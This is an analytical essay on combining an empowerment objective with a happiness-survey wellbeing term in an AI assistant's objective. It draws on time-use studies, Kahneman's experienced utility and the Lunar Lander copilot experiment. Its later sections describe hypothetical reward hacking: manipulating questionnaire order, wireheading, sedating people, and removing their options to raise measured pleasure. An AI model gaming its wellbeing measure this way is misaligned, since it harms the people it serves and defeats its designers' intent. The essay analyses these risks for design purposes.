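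Bone and colleagues found, however, that for all eight of their activity types, people were happier, and less sad, stressed, tired or in pain, when they considered the activity very meaningful. Dinner with close friends could easily score well on both meaning and happiness. The credit for television and other quiet relaxation is more likely to depend on which measure the designer picks.

### How trustworthy are the ratings?

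Nobody can check a feeling against an outside record, so researchers look for indirect signs that people are reporting what they felt. For example, experience sampling shows that tiredness falls until about noon and then rises, though most people would probably guess that it builds steadily from morning to night. The women in the Texas DRM study reported the same V-shaped pattern, which they would be unlikely to do if they were only describing what they thought a day was like. In another check, women in PATS reported lower life satisfaction if it was raining during the interview, but the rain did not significantly affect how they rated their feelings from the day before.

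Krueger and a colleague also ran a more direct test with 168 workers in New York State. For three days, a handheld device prompted the workers six times a day to record their feelings. A day after each of these days, they answered the PATS questions about it by telephone. How well the two methods agreed depended on what the researchers compared:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Happiness at the same moment | 0.41 |
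| Pain at the same moment | 0.54 |
| U-index of each kind of activity | 0.83 |
| Each person's average happiness | 0.75 (0.92 after adjusting for the small number of moments sampled) |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method*, which reports two further studies of the same moments, also found that agreement varied considerably with the level of analysis. Recalled ratings are therefore good enough to show that people generally feel better socializing than working. They are much less reliable as a record of how one person felt at a particular moment, which is closer to what an assistant would need to learn from a particular user's evenings.

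Repeating a survey gives a second check. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports that when people answered the same questions about their lives again, after nearly four weeks on average, the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.80 for a multi-question scale and about 0.67 for single questions. Krueger and colleagues give an indirect figure for feelings during the day. In the Texas DRM study, life satisfaction and net affect (positive feelings minus negative ones) correlated at 0.44, or about 0.70 after correcting for unreliable answers. That correction implies that repeated measurements correlate at about 0.63, taking the two measures together. This is below 1 partly because people's days really do differ.

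The order of the questions affects the answers. PATS interviewers asked about the six feelings in one of six orders, chosen at random. Happiness averaged 4.35 when they asked about it first and 3.99 when they asked about it last. That difference of 0.36 is larger than the gap between socializing and relaxing in the same survey. Randomizing the order keeps this effect from distorting comparisons within PATS, but the effect could mislead a designer who took ratings for different activities from different surveys. Question order had no significant effect on the U-index.

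People also differ in how they use a scale. Krueger and colleagues surveyed 810 women in Columbus, Ohio, and 820 in Rennes, France. The Americans were twice as likely to say they were very satisfied with their lives (26% against 13%), yet they spent more of their time in an unpleasant state (a U-index of 18.8% against 16.0%). The researchers think the Americans simply answered more emphatically.

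If they are right, adding up rating-hours across people will give extra credit to people who tend to choose high numbers. But different numbers can also reflect different feelings. Krueger and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17 people had the same hot object pressed against their legs. Those who reported more pain showed more activity in several brain regions.

The surveys miss some people and some activities. Only 37% of the people Gallup tried to interview for PATS completed it, and Bone and colleagues report that the American Time Use Survey's response rate fell from 56.9% in 2010 to 39.4% in 2021. Until March 2013, because of an error in the Well-Being Module, interviewers hardly ever asked about the last eligible activity of the day, which was often television. Researchers use statistical weights to correct for both problems, but weights cannot recover the feelings of people unlike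 anyone who answered.

None of these checks would justify replacing the diary with a question about what people like in general. Krueger and colleagues asked 252 women, recruited in the same way as the Texas sample, how much they liked or disliked thirteen activities in general, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the diaries. Socializing after work ranked first in the diaries but seventh in the general ratings, while child care ranked ninth in the diaries and second in the general ratings.

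One explanation is that a general question prompts people to work out how much they ought to enjoy something, and few parents want to tell an interviewer that they dislike looking after their children. People can also misremember how they felt. Krueger and colleagues describe a study in which owners of luxury cars believed that they generally felt much better while driving than owners of economy cars did. When the drivers reported on particular journeys, the two groups differed only when they were driving for fun, which was 2% of the time. An assistant that asked its user "Do you enjoy seeing friends?" would be collecting the same kind of belief, and might well give an evening with friends too little credit.

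### What would another hour add?

Even a perfectly accurate survey would report only an average over people who had already chosen an activity. An assistant deciding whether to keep someone's evening free needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference an extra hour of the activity would make to that person.

Suppose Ana would rate an hour at a party 5 and an hour of reading 4, while Ben would rate the party 2 and the reading 4. Each does what they prefer, so Ana goes out and Ben stays in. In a survey of that evening, parties would average 5 and reading 4. An assistant that used these averages as a forecast would send Ben to the party, expecting him to rate each hour there one point higher than an hour of reading, but he would rate it two points lower.

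Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing each person's episodes with the same person's other episodes. Krueger and colleagues did so for the U-index in PATS:

| Activity | U-index | U-index after removing differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Sports and exercise | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Socializing | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Relaxing and leisure | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Watching television | 18.1% | 15.7% |
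| Working | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Education | 32.3% | 28.7% |

Exercise's lead shrinks because people who exercise tend to have better days anyway. Television's score rises, which suggests that its raw figure partly reflects who watches it. The figure for socializing hardly changes, so little of its good score can come from cheerful people socializing more. But this method can't show how Ben would feel at parties, because he never goes to any.

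Comparing the same person's ratings across activities also ignores when they choose to do each one. Someone may call a friend when they feel lively and turn on the television when they are worn out. Their ratings would then favour friends over television even if swapping the two on a given night would not change how they felt. Bone and colleagues raise this problem for their own results, since mood influences what people do and what they do influences their mood.

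The extra hour may also be less enjoyable than the earlier ones. The fourth hour of a party is rarely as good as the first, and people may get used to a pleasure that comes more often. The gain also depends on what the extra time replaces. Taking the PATS averages at face value, three hours of socializing would add about 2.5 rating-hours if they replaced television and 0.75 if they replaced relaxing, but would subtract about 1 if they replaced exercise.

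The name of an activity is a weak guide to how it feels. Krueger and colleagues sorted the PATS episodes into more than seventy kinds of activity and found that these accounted for only 6% of the variation in happiness from one episode to the next. Most of the variation must therefore come from other things, such as the person's temperament or how the conversation goes. An assistant that could see only the word "dinner" in a calendar would know very little about how the dinner would feel. Krueger and colleagues caution that their method is descriptive, and that a higher average for socializing than for paid work does not mean that people should socialize more and work less.

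In *The duration of daily activities has no impact*, Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) tracked momentary happiness in a group of students and in a more varied international panel, and found that people who spent longer in happier activities did not report being happier overall. This could mean that extra time adds little, or that people take little account of time when they sum up how happy they are. The second explanation fits earlier research, cited by Krueger and colleagues, in which people who looked back on an experience ignored its length and gave too much weight to its peak and its end. Henwood and colleagues treat their result as a challenge to the tools researchers use to measure happiness.

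The second reading would also weaken the evidence for a two-hour limit on socializing. Folk and colleagues relied on people's judgments of the whole previous day, and a person who ignores duration might judge a day with two good hours the same as a day with four. A sum of rating-hours would count the third and fourth hours in full, so the two methods can give different answers about whether those hours were worthwhile.

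To estimate the marginal effect properly, researchers would need an experiment that gave randomly chosen people more time for an activity and compared their ratings with everyone else's. Krueger and colleagues recommend using PATS or a similar survey in public policy experiments for much the same reason. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist who was not involved in Folk and Dunn's study, told Sima that its results match experiments in which socializing tends to make people happier. That makes it more likely that an extra evening with friends would help most people, but it does not establish whether an assistant should expect 0.83 points an hour, 0.16 or something else for the person it is helping.

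## How would a wellbeing term be added, and how much weight would it need?

Suppose a designer accepts the survey averages, faults included, as a forecast of how an evening will feel. The simplest way to use them is to add them to the empowerment score:

$$J = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left(\mathfrak{E}_t + w\, v_t\, h_t\right)$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}_t$ is the person's empowerment in bits at step $t$, $v_t$ is the happiness rating of the current activity, $h_t$ is the length of the step in hours, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The weight $w$ is the number of bits the assistant would give up for one rating-hour.

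In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) studied a sum of the same form, with one weight on reward and another on the agent's own empowerment, rather than that of a person it was helping. They proved that the best achievable value of each state is unique and that a step-by-step calculation converges to it. In a small grid world, shifting weight from empowerment to reward moved the highest values from squares with many exits to squares near the goal.

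In simulated robots, combining reward with empowerment often sped up early learning but did not always help. Leibfried and colleagues explain that the two signals partly conflict when a state brings high reward but low empowerment, as an evening with friends may do. They suggest changing the weights during training, but their theory does not determine what the weights should be.

### What the assistant would need to know

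To set $v_t$, the assistant needs a classifier that recognizes what the person is doing. Dinner with friends could count as eating or as socializing. In the telephone survey (PATS), Krueger and colleagues found average happiness of 4.57 for eating and 4.74 for socializing, so the choice of label changes the total for a three-hour dinner by about half a rating-hour.

The assistant also needs a way to turn the label into a number. A table of survey averages gives everyone the same number for the same label. A predictor trained on the person's own ratings could do better, but the person would have to keep rating their evenings.

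The exchange rate is harder to find. Krueger and colleagues describe how economists could put a price on time that feels better, for example from the pay workers give up for a more pleasant job or from what people spend on vacations. This assumes that people choose rationally, and Krueger and colleagues decided not to do it. A designer could similarly estimate the exchange rate from the options people give up for pleasant evenings, but would then be inferring their preferences from their behaviour, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

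Any such sum also treats the step from 3 to 4 on the happiness scale as equal to the step from 5 to 6. Krueger and colleagues accept that one could reasonably doubt this assumption.

### The three-hour evening

In the earlier example, a course leaves 8 outcomes reachable (3 bits), while dinner with friends and television leave 4 each (2 bits). The outcomes are invented and the ratings are averages over strangers, so the weights below are illustrative. Krueger and colleagues' comparison of PATS with the Texas diary study (DRM) has no row for courses, so the course gets the rating for working.

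In PATS, socializing has an average rating of 4.74 and working 3.82, so three hours of dinner bring 3 × 0.92 = 2.76 more rating-hours than the course. The course leads by 1 bit of empowerment, so dinner wins when $2.76w$ exceeds 1, or when the weight $w$ is above 0.36 bits per rating-hour. Television rates only 0.09 points above working and gains 0.27 rating-hours, so the weight must be above 3.7 for television to beat the course.

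| Ratings used | Dinner's gain over the course (rating-hours) | Dinner wins above | Television's gain over the course (rating-hours) | Television wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATS, working | 2.76 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| DRM, working | 2.22 | 0.45 | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| PATS, education in place of working | 3.36 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| PATS, working, after removing differences between people | 2.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 2.0 |

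Dinner's threshold is nearly the same on the DRM and PATS figures, but television's is more than six times as high on PATS. On nights when the friends are busy, an assistant with a weight of 1 would favour an evening of television if it used the DRM figures and the course if it used PATS.

Television's threshold is unstable because it is 1 divided by a very small gain. Television rated only 0.09 points above working in PATS, a quarter of the difference that question order made to average happiness in the same survey. If television had rated a tenth of a point lower, it would have fallen below working, and no positive weight could have made it score higher than working overall.

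Each bit doubles the number of reachable outcomes, so at a weight of 0.36, an hour spent one point happier is worth as much as having 28% more outcomes. At 3.7, it is worth as much as having thirteen times as many. Doubling someone's outcomes offsets the same amount of happiness whether they start with 4 or 4,000, though someone who already has 4,000 may have little use for more.

The required weights also depend on how feeling is measured. The wellbeing term could instead count unpleasant hours avoided, using the U-index from PATS. Compared with working, three hours of socializing avoid 0.40 unpleasant hours and three hours of television avoid 0.26. Dinner then needs a weight above 2.5 bits per unpleasant hour, and television needs one above 3.8. Television's threshold is about one and a half times dinner's on this measure, compared with ten times using the happiness ratings.

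### How long the extra bit lasts

These calculations count the course's extra bit once, at the end of the evening. But the formula adds up empowerment at every step, so it would count a lasting gain repeatedly, and the pleasure of dinner only during the dinner.

With one step a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, a permanent extra bit adds up to about 100 bits, which raises the weight dinner needs from 0.36 to about 36. If the course's advantage faded after a week, the threshold would be about 2.5. Hourly steps with the same discounting per day would count each bit 24 times as often, making the threshold 24 times as high. A weight can therefore be interpreted only if its time unit is given. One remedy is to credit only the change in empowerment at each step, so that a lasting gain counts once.

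### Where zero lies

The happiness scale starts at 0, but a designer could just as well subtract 3 from every rating. Each three-hour activity would then lose 9 rating-hours, so the differences between the course, dinner and television would stay the same. The choice of zero point doesn't affect comparisons between alternatives that fill the same number of rated hours.

The scale's zero point no longer cancels out when an assistant can affect how long someone sleeps or lives. The surveys have no ratings for sleep. If sleep counts as 0, an extra hour of television in place of sleep adds 3.91 rating-hours, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the person up. If the designer moves the zero to 4 and still counts sleep as 0, the same hour of television counts as −0.09, and the assistant has a slight reason to encourage sleep instead.

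The effect on lifespan is much larger. A year with 16 waking hours a day, at the PATS average of 4.13, contains about 24,000 rating-hours. At a weight of 0.36, and without discounting, that is worth about 8,700 bits, far more than the difference between a course and a dinner. If the zero were set at 4.13, the wellbeing term would give the extra year no value.

Krueger and colleagues intended the bottom of the scale, "Not at all", as a natural zero that everyone would understand in the same way. But it marks only the absence of happiness, and people rate sadness, stress and pain separately, so an hour rated "Not at all" happy is not necessarily neutral for the person.

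### The lunar lander experiment

Du and colleagues have tested mixing weights on human players, although they mixed empowerment with a reward for completing a task, not with wellbeing. In the game, Lunar Lander, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's inputs and was rewarded for landings at the right site. It received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 actions, but not the site's location.

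The researchers added an empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random continuations from each state. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. For a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. For a pilot that often repeated its previous action, the success rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.3%.

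Twenty people then played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without, and did not know how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated it higher for control too, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Several comments suggested that players gained a steadier craft but lost some control of the side thrusters.

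The game is hard, so a 33% success rate is better than it sounds. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the goal 14% of the time when playing alone and 68.2% of the time with a different kind of copilot, which reduced their autonomy.

Raising the weight on empowerment generally made the copilot focus more on stability, but when the weight was too high, the copilot hovered and prevented landing.

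Stephen Zhao, commenting on Cannell's post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, took the hovering as evidence that empowerment "is not a safe target for optimization". If more empowerment can stop people from doing what they set out to do, an assistant should not simply maximize it. Cannell replied that the problem was tuning, since nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings and this one worked at others. He also thought that little about real life could be inferred from such a short game.

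Both are partly right. As Cannell says, a useful weight existed, but the researchers found it by counting landings. Someone tuning the weight for an evening with friends has no such count, because whether the evening went well is what is in dispute. A longer horizon would not provide one. A designer also can't reuse the figure of 0.001, because it applies to the spread of a spacecraft's final positions, not to bits.

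Research on later assistants gives little more guidance on the weight. Heitzig and Potham say that power is essential for wellbeing, but the robot in their 2025 paper gets no reward apart from human power. They mention that designers could add further terms, such as a penalty for misleading people about how others will behave. The Empower coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* has a probability threshold that its designers must choose, but it controls how much text the assistant writes, not how much empowerment to trade for something else.

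### A minimum, a priority order or a curve

A weighted sum is awkward even with the right weight, because it gives the same answer every evening if the options and ratings stay the same. If each session of the course brings its extra bit, an assistant choosing between the course and dinner for seven free evenings would make the same choice all seven times.

| Rule | With PATS ratings | With DRM ratings |
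|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w$ = 0.4 | 7 dinners | 7 courses |
| Most empowerment, with an average rating of at least 4 | 2 dinners, 5 courses | 3 dinners, 4 courses |
| Empowerment first, wellbeing to break ties | 7 courses | 7 courses |
| Wellbeing first, empowerment to break ties | 7 dinners | 7 dinners |

The minimum of 4 produces a mixed week, which is closer to how most people live. It needs no exchange rate, but the designer has to choose the minimum, and at 3.8 the PATS week would contain no dinners. Enjoyment above the minimum gets no credit. If television were also available, the assistant could replace two of the three DRM dinners with it and still meet the minimum.

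An assistant that chooses at random in proportion to the scores, as Heitzig and Potham's does, would also produce a mixed week if the weight were near the threshold, but by chance rather than because the person had had enough of the course.

A strict priority order needs neither a weight nor a minimum. With empowerment first, wellbeing matters only in a tie. If friends help one another enough that dinner also leaves 8 outcomes within reach, dinner ties with the course and wins on enjoyment. A course that left 9 outcomes would always win, however much more enjoyable dinner was. Exact ties are rare in practice, so the wellbeing term would almost never make a difference. Putting wellbeing first is just as extreme, because on the PATS figures the assistant would choose television over the course for an extra 0.09 points, even if the course opened up a thousand new outcomes.

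Heitzig and Potham limit trade-offs between people's power with a curve that could also be used here. In their objective, a person with $W$ bits of power contributes $-2^{-W}$. Going from 0 bits to 1 adds one half, and all further bits together add no more than another half. The assistant therefore gains nothing overall by taking away one person's last choice between two options to give more power to someone who already has such a choice.

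A designer could apply the same curve to one person's empowerment and enjoyment, scoring an evening as $-2^{-\mathfrak{E}} - 2^{-v}$, where $v$ is its average rating. With the original numbers and PATS ratings, the course scores higher. If the person already has so many options that the course leaves 32 outcomes and dinner leaves 16, dinner scores slightly higher, even though the course still gives 1 bit more empowerment. This seems sensible, since an extra option matters less to someone who already has many. The formula still sets an exchange rate between empowerment and enjoyment, because it counts one rating point the same as one bit.

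### Learned values now, empowerment later

Cannell proposes dividing the work by time. The assistant would use a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He argues that people's values drift, so errors in a model of them compound over the years, and that modelling only the short-term part is much easier. He gives no formula for this division, but one possible version is

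$$\sum_{t<T} \gamma^{t}\, \hat{V}(s_t) + \lambda\, \gamma^{T}\, \mathfrak{E}(s_T)$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the learned estimate of how good state $s_t$ is by the person's values, $T$ is the cutoff between short and long term, and $\lambda$ is the weight on empowerment.

If the cutoff falls at the end of the evening, the model scores the three hours and the bits measure the options that remain afterwards. Ignoring the slight discount, dinner is chosen if the model scores it higher by more than $\lambda$. This is the same weighted sum with the exchange rate inverted, but $\hat{V}$ can now describe a particular person. Ben, who dislikes parties and prefers to read, would no longer have his evening chosen using the average happiness of people who like parties.

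The cutoff is hard to choose. If it comes after one hour, the last two hours of dinner count only for the options they leave. If it comes after ten years, the assistant needs a detailed model of what the person will value over that time, which is what Cannell wanted to avoid. Zhao objected that a cutoff that is too short makes empowerment short-sighted, and one that is too long leads the assistant to stop people from ever spending their money. A fixed cutoff would also cause problems for decisions close to it, and Zhao did not think a flexible one would be easy to build.

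Zhao's own idea was to give the assistant two modes, one for empowering the person and one for inferring a goal and helping with it. Another component would detect when the person meant to commit to something. Once the person had accepted the dinner invitation, the assistant would stop counting options and help them get there on time. Zhao expected this to run into many other problems.

Du and colleagues also want to combine goal inference with empowerment, and their grid experiment suggests how an assistant could switch between them. When the assistant using goal inference left a block on the square the person wanted, switching to empowerment would have led it to move the block away. A person standing motionless beside a block is a fairly clear signal to switch. But if someone is sitting at home on a free evening, the assistant would have to tell whether they were stuck or resting.

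## What happens if the added term measures pleasure?

A hedonic wellbeing term rewards an assistant for how good a person's moments feel. The obvious way to calculate it is to multiply each moment's rating by its duration and add the results. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) sets out the conditions under which such a sum makes sense.

Experienced utility, the pleasure or pain a person feels, differs from decision utility, the value their choices reveal. For example, a man with severe amnesia might own two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either. The toasters have the same decision utility, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

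### From moments to a total

The theory starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a single moment feels. Zero stands for a moment that is neither, much as water can feel neither hot nor cold. A profile records instant utility throughout an experience. Kahneman and colleagues propose four conditions for comparing the total utility of profiles:

- Adding neutral time to a profile does not change its total.
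- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing part of a profile with something that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.
- If two profiles gain the same number of points for the same length of time, their ranking does not change.

Given some technical assumptions, the first three conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by $\int v(u(t))\,dt$. Here $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and keeps zero at zero. This version allows the step from 5 to 6 to count for more than the step from 3 to 4. If the fourth condition holds along with the first two, all steps count equally and $v$ drops out:

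$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

An example shows why. Two evenings each have one hour at 4 and one neutral hour at 0. If the neutral hour of one evening and the good hour of the other each rise by a point, the evenings still tie under the fourth condition, so hours of 4 and 1 are worth the same as hours of 5 and 0. A point adds the same value to any hour, so only the sum matters.

A sum of survey ratings resembles this integral but does not fully meet the conditions. In the theory, zero means a neutral feeling, but a survey's zero may not. The theory also gives later moments full weight, whereas the combined objective discounts them. Finally, the theory evaluates feelings rather than activities. Whether someone prefers to walk or read in the afternoon may depend on whether they played tennis or sat at a computer that morning. A profile that records how the afternoon felt accounts for this, but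 a table that gives every walk the same number will misrate some afternoons.

*Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 reply, argues that suitable experiences may be hard to find even with good measurements. The measurements must capture every relevant aspect of how a moment feels, and each experience must be independent of those it is combined with.

The result also does not establish that pleasure is what matters. Kahneman and colleagues apply it only given a separate value judgment that experienced utility is the right criterion, and a designer who adds a hedonic term is making that judgment.

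### Why not ask people how it was?

If an assistant skipped the diary and asked for an overall rating afterwards, the answer would not be the sum of the person's feelings from moment to moment. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people watched short film clips and moved a slider to show how they felt. The average of their feelings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their overall ratings well, with correlations of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the length of the clip made almost no difference. Colonoscopies at a Toronto hospital lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with how bad patients later said the procedure was.

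People also choose based on what they remember. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. When the researchers asked which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

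An assistant rewarded for good memories would have reason to exploit this. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients judged the whole procedure more favorably. The researchers wanted to know whether a better memory would make patients more willing to return, which could benefit their health. If the term instead summed how each moment felt, the extra minute would count only as added discomfort.

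Diaries help because they record the length of each episode by the clock, but people still have to remember how it felt. In *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, Loewenstein (2009) gives the example of cycling to work and arguing with a driver near the end. He would rate the whole ride as unpleasant, even if most of it was fine. The fifteen-minute intervals in the telephone survey (PATS) reduce this problem, since a bad few minutes can affect the rating of only a short stretch.

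Loewenstein also doubts that giving peaks extra weight is a mistake. People call a trip to the Grand Canyon wonderful even if they spent most of it on uncomfortable journeys. If they are right, adding up pleasure hour by hour undervalues the trip. The experiments cannot settle this because they used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and the people in them were passive. A long dinner with friends differs in all these respects.

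### Credit for the evening itself

A hedonic term is attractive mainly because it directly credits autotelic activities, which people do for their own sake. Krueger and colleagues build on an older idea in economics called process benefits, the satisfaction of doing something as distinct from having it done. Someone may enjoy painting a house whether or not they care about having it freshly painted.

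A pleasure term fixes the worst fault of the option count by crediting leisure that opens no future options. At the PATS average for socializing, a three-hour dinner with friends adds about 14 rating-hours, even if the friends move abroad permanently the next morning.

### Raising the score without improving the life

Counting only pleasure is also dangerous, because an assistant can then try to produce pleasure, or just a report of it, in whatever way is easiest.

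Reports of pleasure are easier to manipulate than pleasure itself. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) describes a 1987 experiment in which Norbert Schwarz left a dime on a photocopier for half of his participants to find. Those who found it reported much higher satisfaction with their lives. Such influences have less effect on answers about particular episodes, but they still have some. In PATS, question order shifted ratings by 0.36 points, which would add up to 5.8 rating-hours over 16 waking hours. At a weight of 0.36 bits per rating-hour, the lowest at which dinner beats the course, an assistant could gain 2 bits a day by reordering a questionnaire, as much as if it had quadrupled the number of outcomes within the person's reach. A designer can prevent this by having a separate program ask the questions in random order.

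Changing the mood itself is harder to block. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to electrically stimulate certain parts of their brains. AI researchers call this kind of shortcut "wireheading", in which a system gets the reward signal without the achievement the signal was meant to track.

The empowerment term offers some resistance, because a person lost in stimulation can do very little. Suppose a device would make someone rate all three hours of the evening at 6, the top of the scale, but leave only one outcome within reach afterwards. Suppose also that a pill would produce the same ratings and leave as many outcomes as dinner does. With the invented outcomes from before and PATS ratings, the scores are:

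| Evening | Bits | Rating-hours | Score at $w$ = 0.4 | Score at $w$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 3 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Device | 0 | 18 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Pill | 2 | 18 | 9.2 | 12.8 |

If we leave the pill aside, the assistant chooses dinner only when the weight is between 0.36 and 0.53. At lower weights it chooses the course, and at higher weights it chooses the device. With ratings from the Texas diary study, no weight makes it choose dinner, because any weight high enough for dinner to beat the course is also high enough for the device to beat both.

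The objective ranks the pill above dinner at any positive weight on pleasure. The empowerment term measures a person's options, so it doesn't penalize a pleasure that leaves them unchanged, even an artificial one.

The protection is also weakest for people who have few options to lose. If dinner left 1,024 outcomes within reach (10 bits), the weight would have to exceed 2.6 for the objective to favor the device. For someone confined to bed, with only a handful of outcomes within reach, a much smaller weight would be enough.

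The length of a time step can decide whether the objective favours wireheading. Permanent stimulation that moves someone from the PATS average of 4.13 to a constant 6 adds about 30 rating-hours a day, or nearly 11 bits at a weight of 0.36. If the objective counts empowerment once a day, that gain would outweigh reducing a person with 1,700 reachable outcomes to just one. If it counts empowerment every hour, losing a single bit subtracts 24 bits a day, so the assistant leaves the person alone.

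Some drugs lift mood without being a shortcut. Kahneman and Krueger list antidepressants among the ways to reduce misery, and someone who recovers from depression can usually do more than before. Using both terms helps distinguish successful treatment from sedation, because treatment would tend to raise both, whereas sedation might raise the mood score while lowering empowerment.

### Losses that stop hurting

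People get used to many changes, so a serious loss may have little lasting effect on how they feel. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied people with kidney failure who depended on a machine to filter their blood. For a week, the researchers used handheld devices to sample the moods of these patients and of healthy people matched for age, sex, race and education. They found no significant difference in average mood.

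This does not prove that the two groups felt the same. The study was small: the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists 49 respondents. A later study of 156 patients, *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, found that many had worse moods and more fatigue after treatment than at similar times on other days. It compared patients with themselves, not with healthy people, so it does not contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that patients can feel worse for some hours even when their average mood is reassuring.

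Kahneman and Krueger considered whether people who adapt have simply lowered their standards. If so, patients would say they were satisfied with life even though their days contained fewer pleasant moments. The dialysis results count against this, because the patients' momentary moods resembled those of healthy people. Another explanation is that people pay less attention to an illness once it stops being new.

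A hedonic term might barely change when someone goes on dialysis. An option count would fall, because regular treatment takes up time and makes it harder to travel or hold certain jobs. The same applies to leisure. If someone's friends drifted away and they got used to evenings alone, the hedonic term could return to its old level even though they could no longer spend an evening with friends.

A hedonist might answer that people who feel as good as before have lost little, and that outsiders only imagine otherwise. Healthy people in the study did fail to predict how well patients would adapt. Loewenstein replies that patients themselves say they would pay money, or accept a risk of death, to regain their health. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to The Psychologist, the dialysis patients also believed that their moods would be much better if they had never been ill.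 They might be willing to make these sacrifices for a gain in happiness that would not last.

A study by Loewenstein and two colleagues is a harder case for hedonists. They followed 71 people after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag. Over six months, people whose colostomy was permanent became happier, while those who might later have it reversed did not. Loewenstein does not conclude that surgeons should stop performing reversible colostomies, since not having a colostomy is much better than having one.

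A combined objective could get this wrong. Suppose the chance of reversal is worth 1 extra bit, counted daily, and the weight is again 0.36. The permanent operation would then score higher if it raised average happiness by more than 0.17 points. Loewenstein's study measured happiness with life as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the difference in daily mood would be that large. But the example shows how an assistant might close off possibilities because people are more content once they stop hoping.

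### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A person floating in a tank would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do these things and not just have the experience of doing them. If that is right, they care about more than how their lives feel.

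Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and whether they would leave. About half chose to stay, even when their real life was that of a rich artist in Monaco. De Brigard suggested that much of the reluctance to plug in comes from status quo bias, a preference for one's current situation. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, objected that the same bias affects answers to the reversed question. When he asked about a stranger who had already spent time both inside and outside a machine, opinion was split fairly evenly.

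These experiments make it hard to treat a refusal to plug in as proof against hedonism. They don't show that hedonism is right either, since many people still preferred reality after the researchers reduced or reversed the bias. The results also matter for consent, because many more people would probably approve if an assistant asked them only after plugging them in than if it asked beforehand.

Whether an empowerment term would keep an assistant from using such a machine depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are states of the outside world, a person in a tank has almost no influence and scores close to zero. In Klyubin and colleagues' original measure, outcomes are what the creature can perceive. A person in Nozick's machine would score badly on that measure too, because the machine runs a programme chosen in advance. But a person in an interactive simulation that responded richly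 to their choices could score very well, which would satisfy both the empowerment term and the pleasure term.

### A partial measure becomes a target

Economists had a more practical version of this argument in 2009. Krueger and colleagues proposed tracking how well a society is doing with time diaries and the U-index, the share of time in which a negative feeling is strongest. Loewenstein objected that moment-to-moment happiness misses much of what makes life worthwhile. His father spent part of the Second World War in a prison camp, so hungry that he dug up worms to eat, and later called that time the peak experience of his life. Loewenstein spent a Thanksgiving holiday helping to care for his wife's ailing father. Those days would have rated badly, but they expressed the family's love for him. By contrast, the drugged and contented society of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* would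 score almost perfectly on the U-index.

Hurst (2009), in *Thoughts on "National Time Accounting"*, pointed out that people often seek negative feelings. They choose sad films and stressful thrillers, and Hurst kept watching the Miami Dolphins through a season in which they lost 15 of 16 games. Hurst was also puzzled that Americans watched about 16 hours of television a week but listened to only about 12 minutes of music, although music had a U-index of zero and television one of 18.1%. Hurst argued that either people persistently choose badly or the index does not capture what they get from television.

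Television's score matters because people now watch much more television. In the original calculation, the share of men's time that was unpleasant fell by 6.2% between 1965 and 2003. When Hurst had the calculation redone with television given the same score as music, the share fell by 11.7%.

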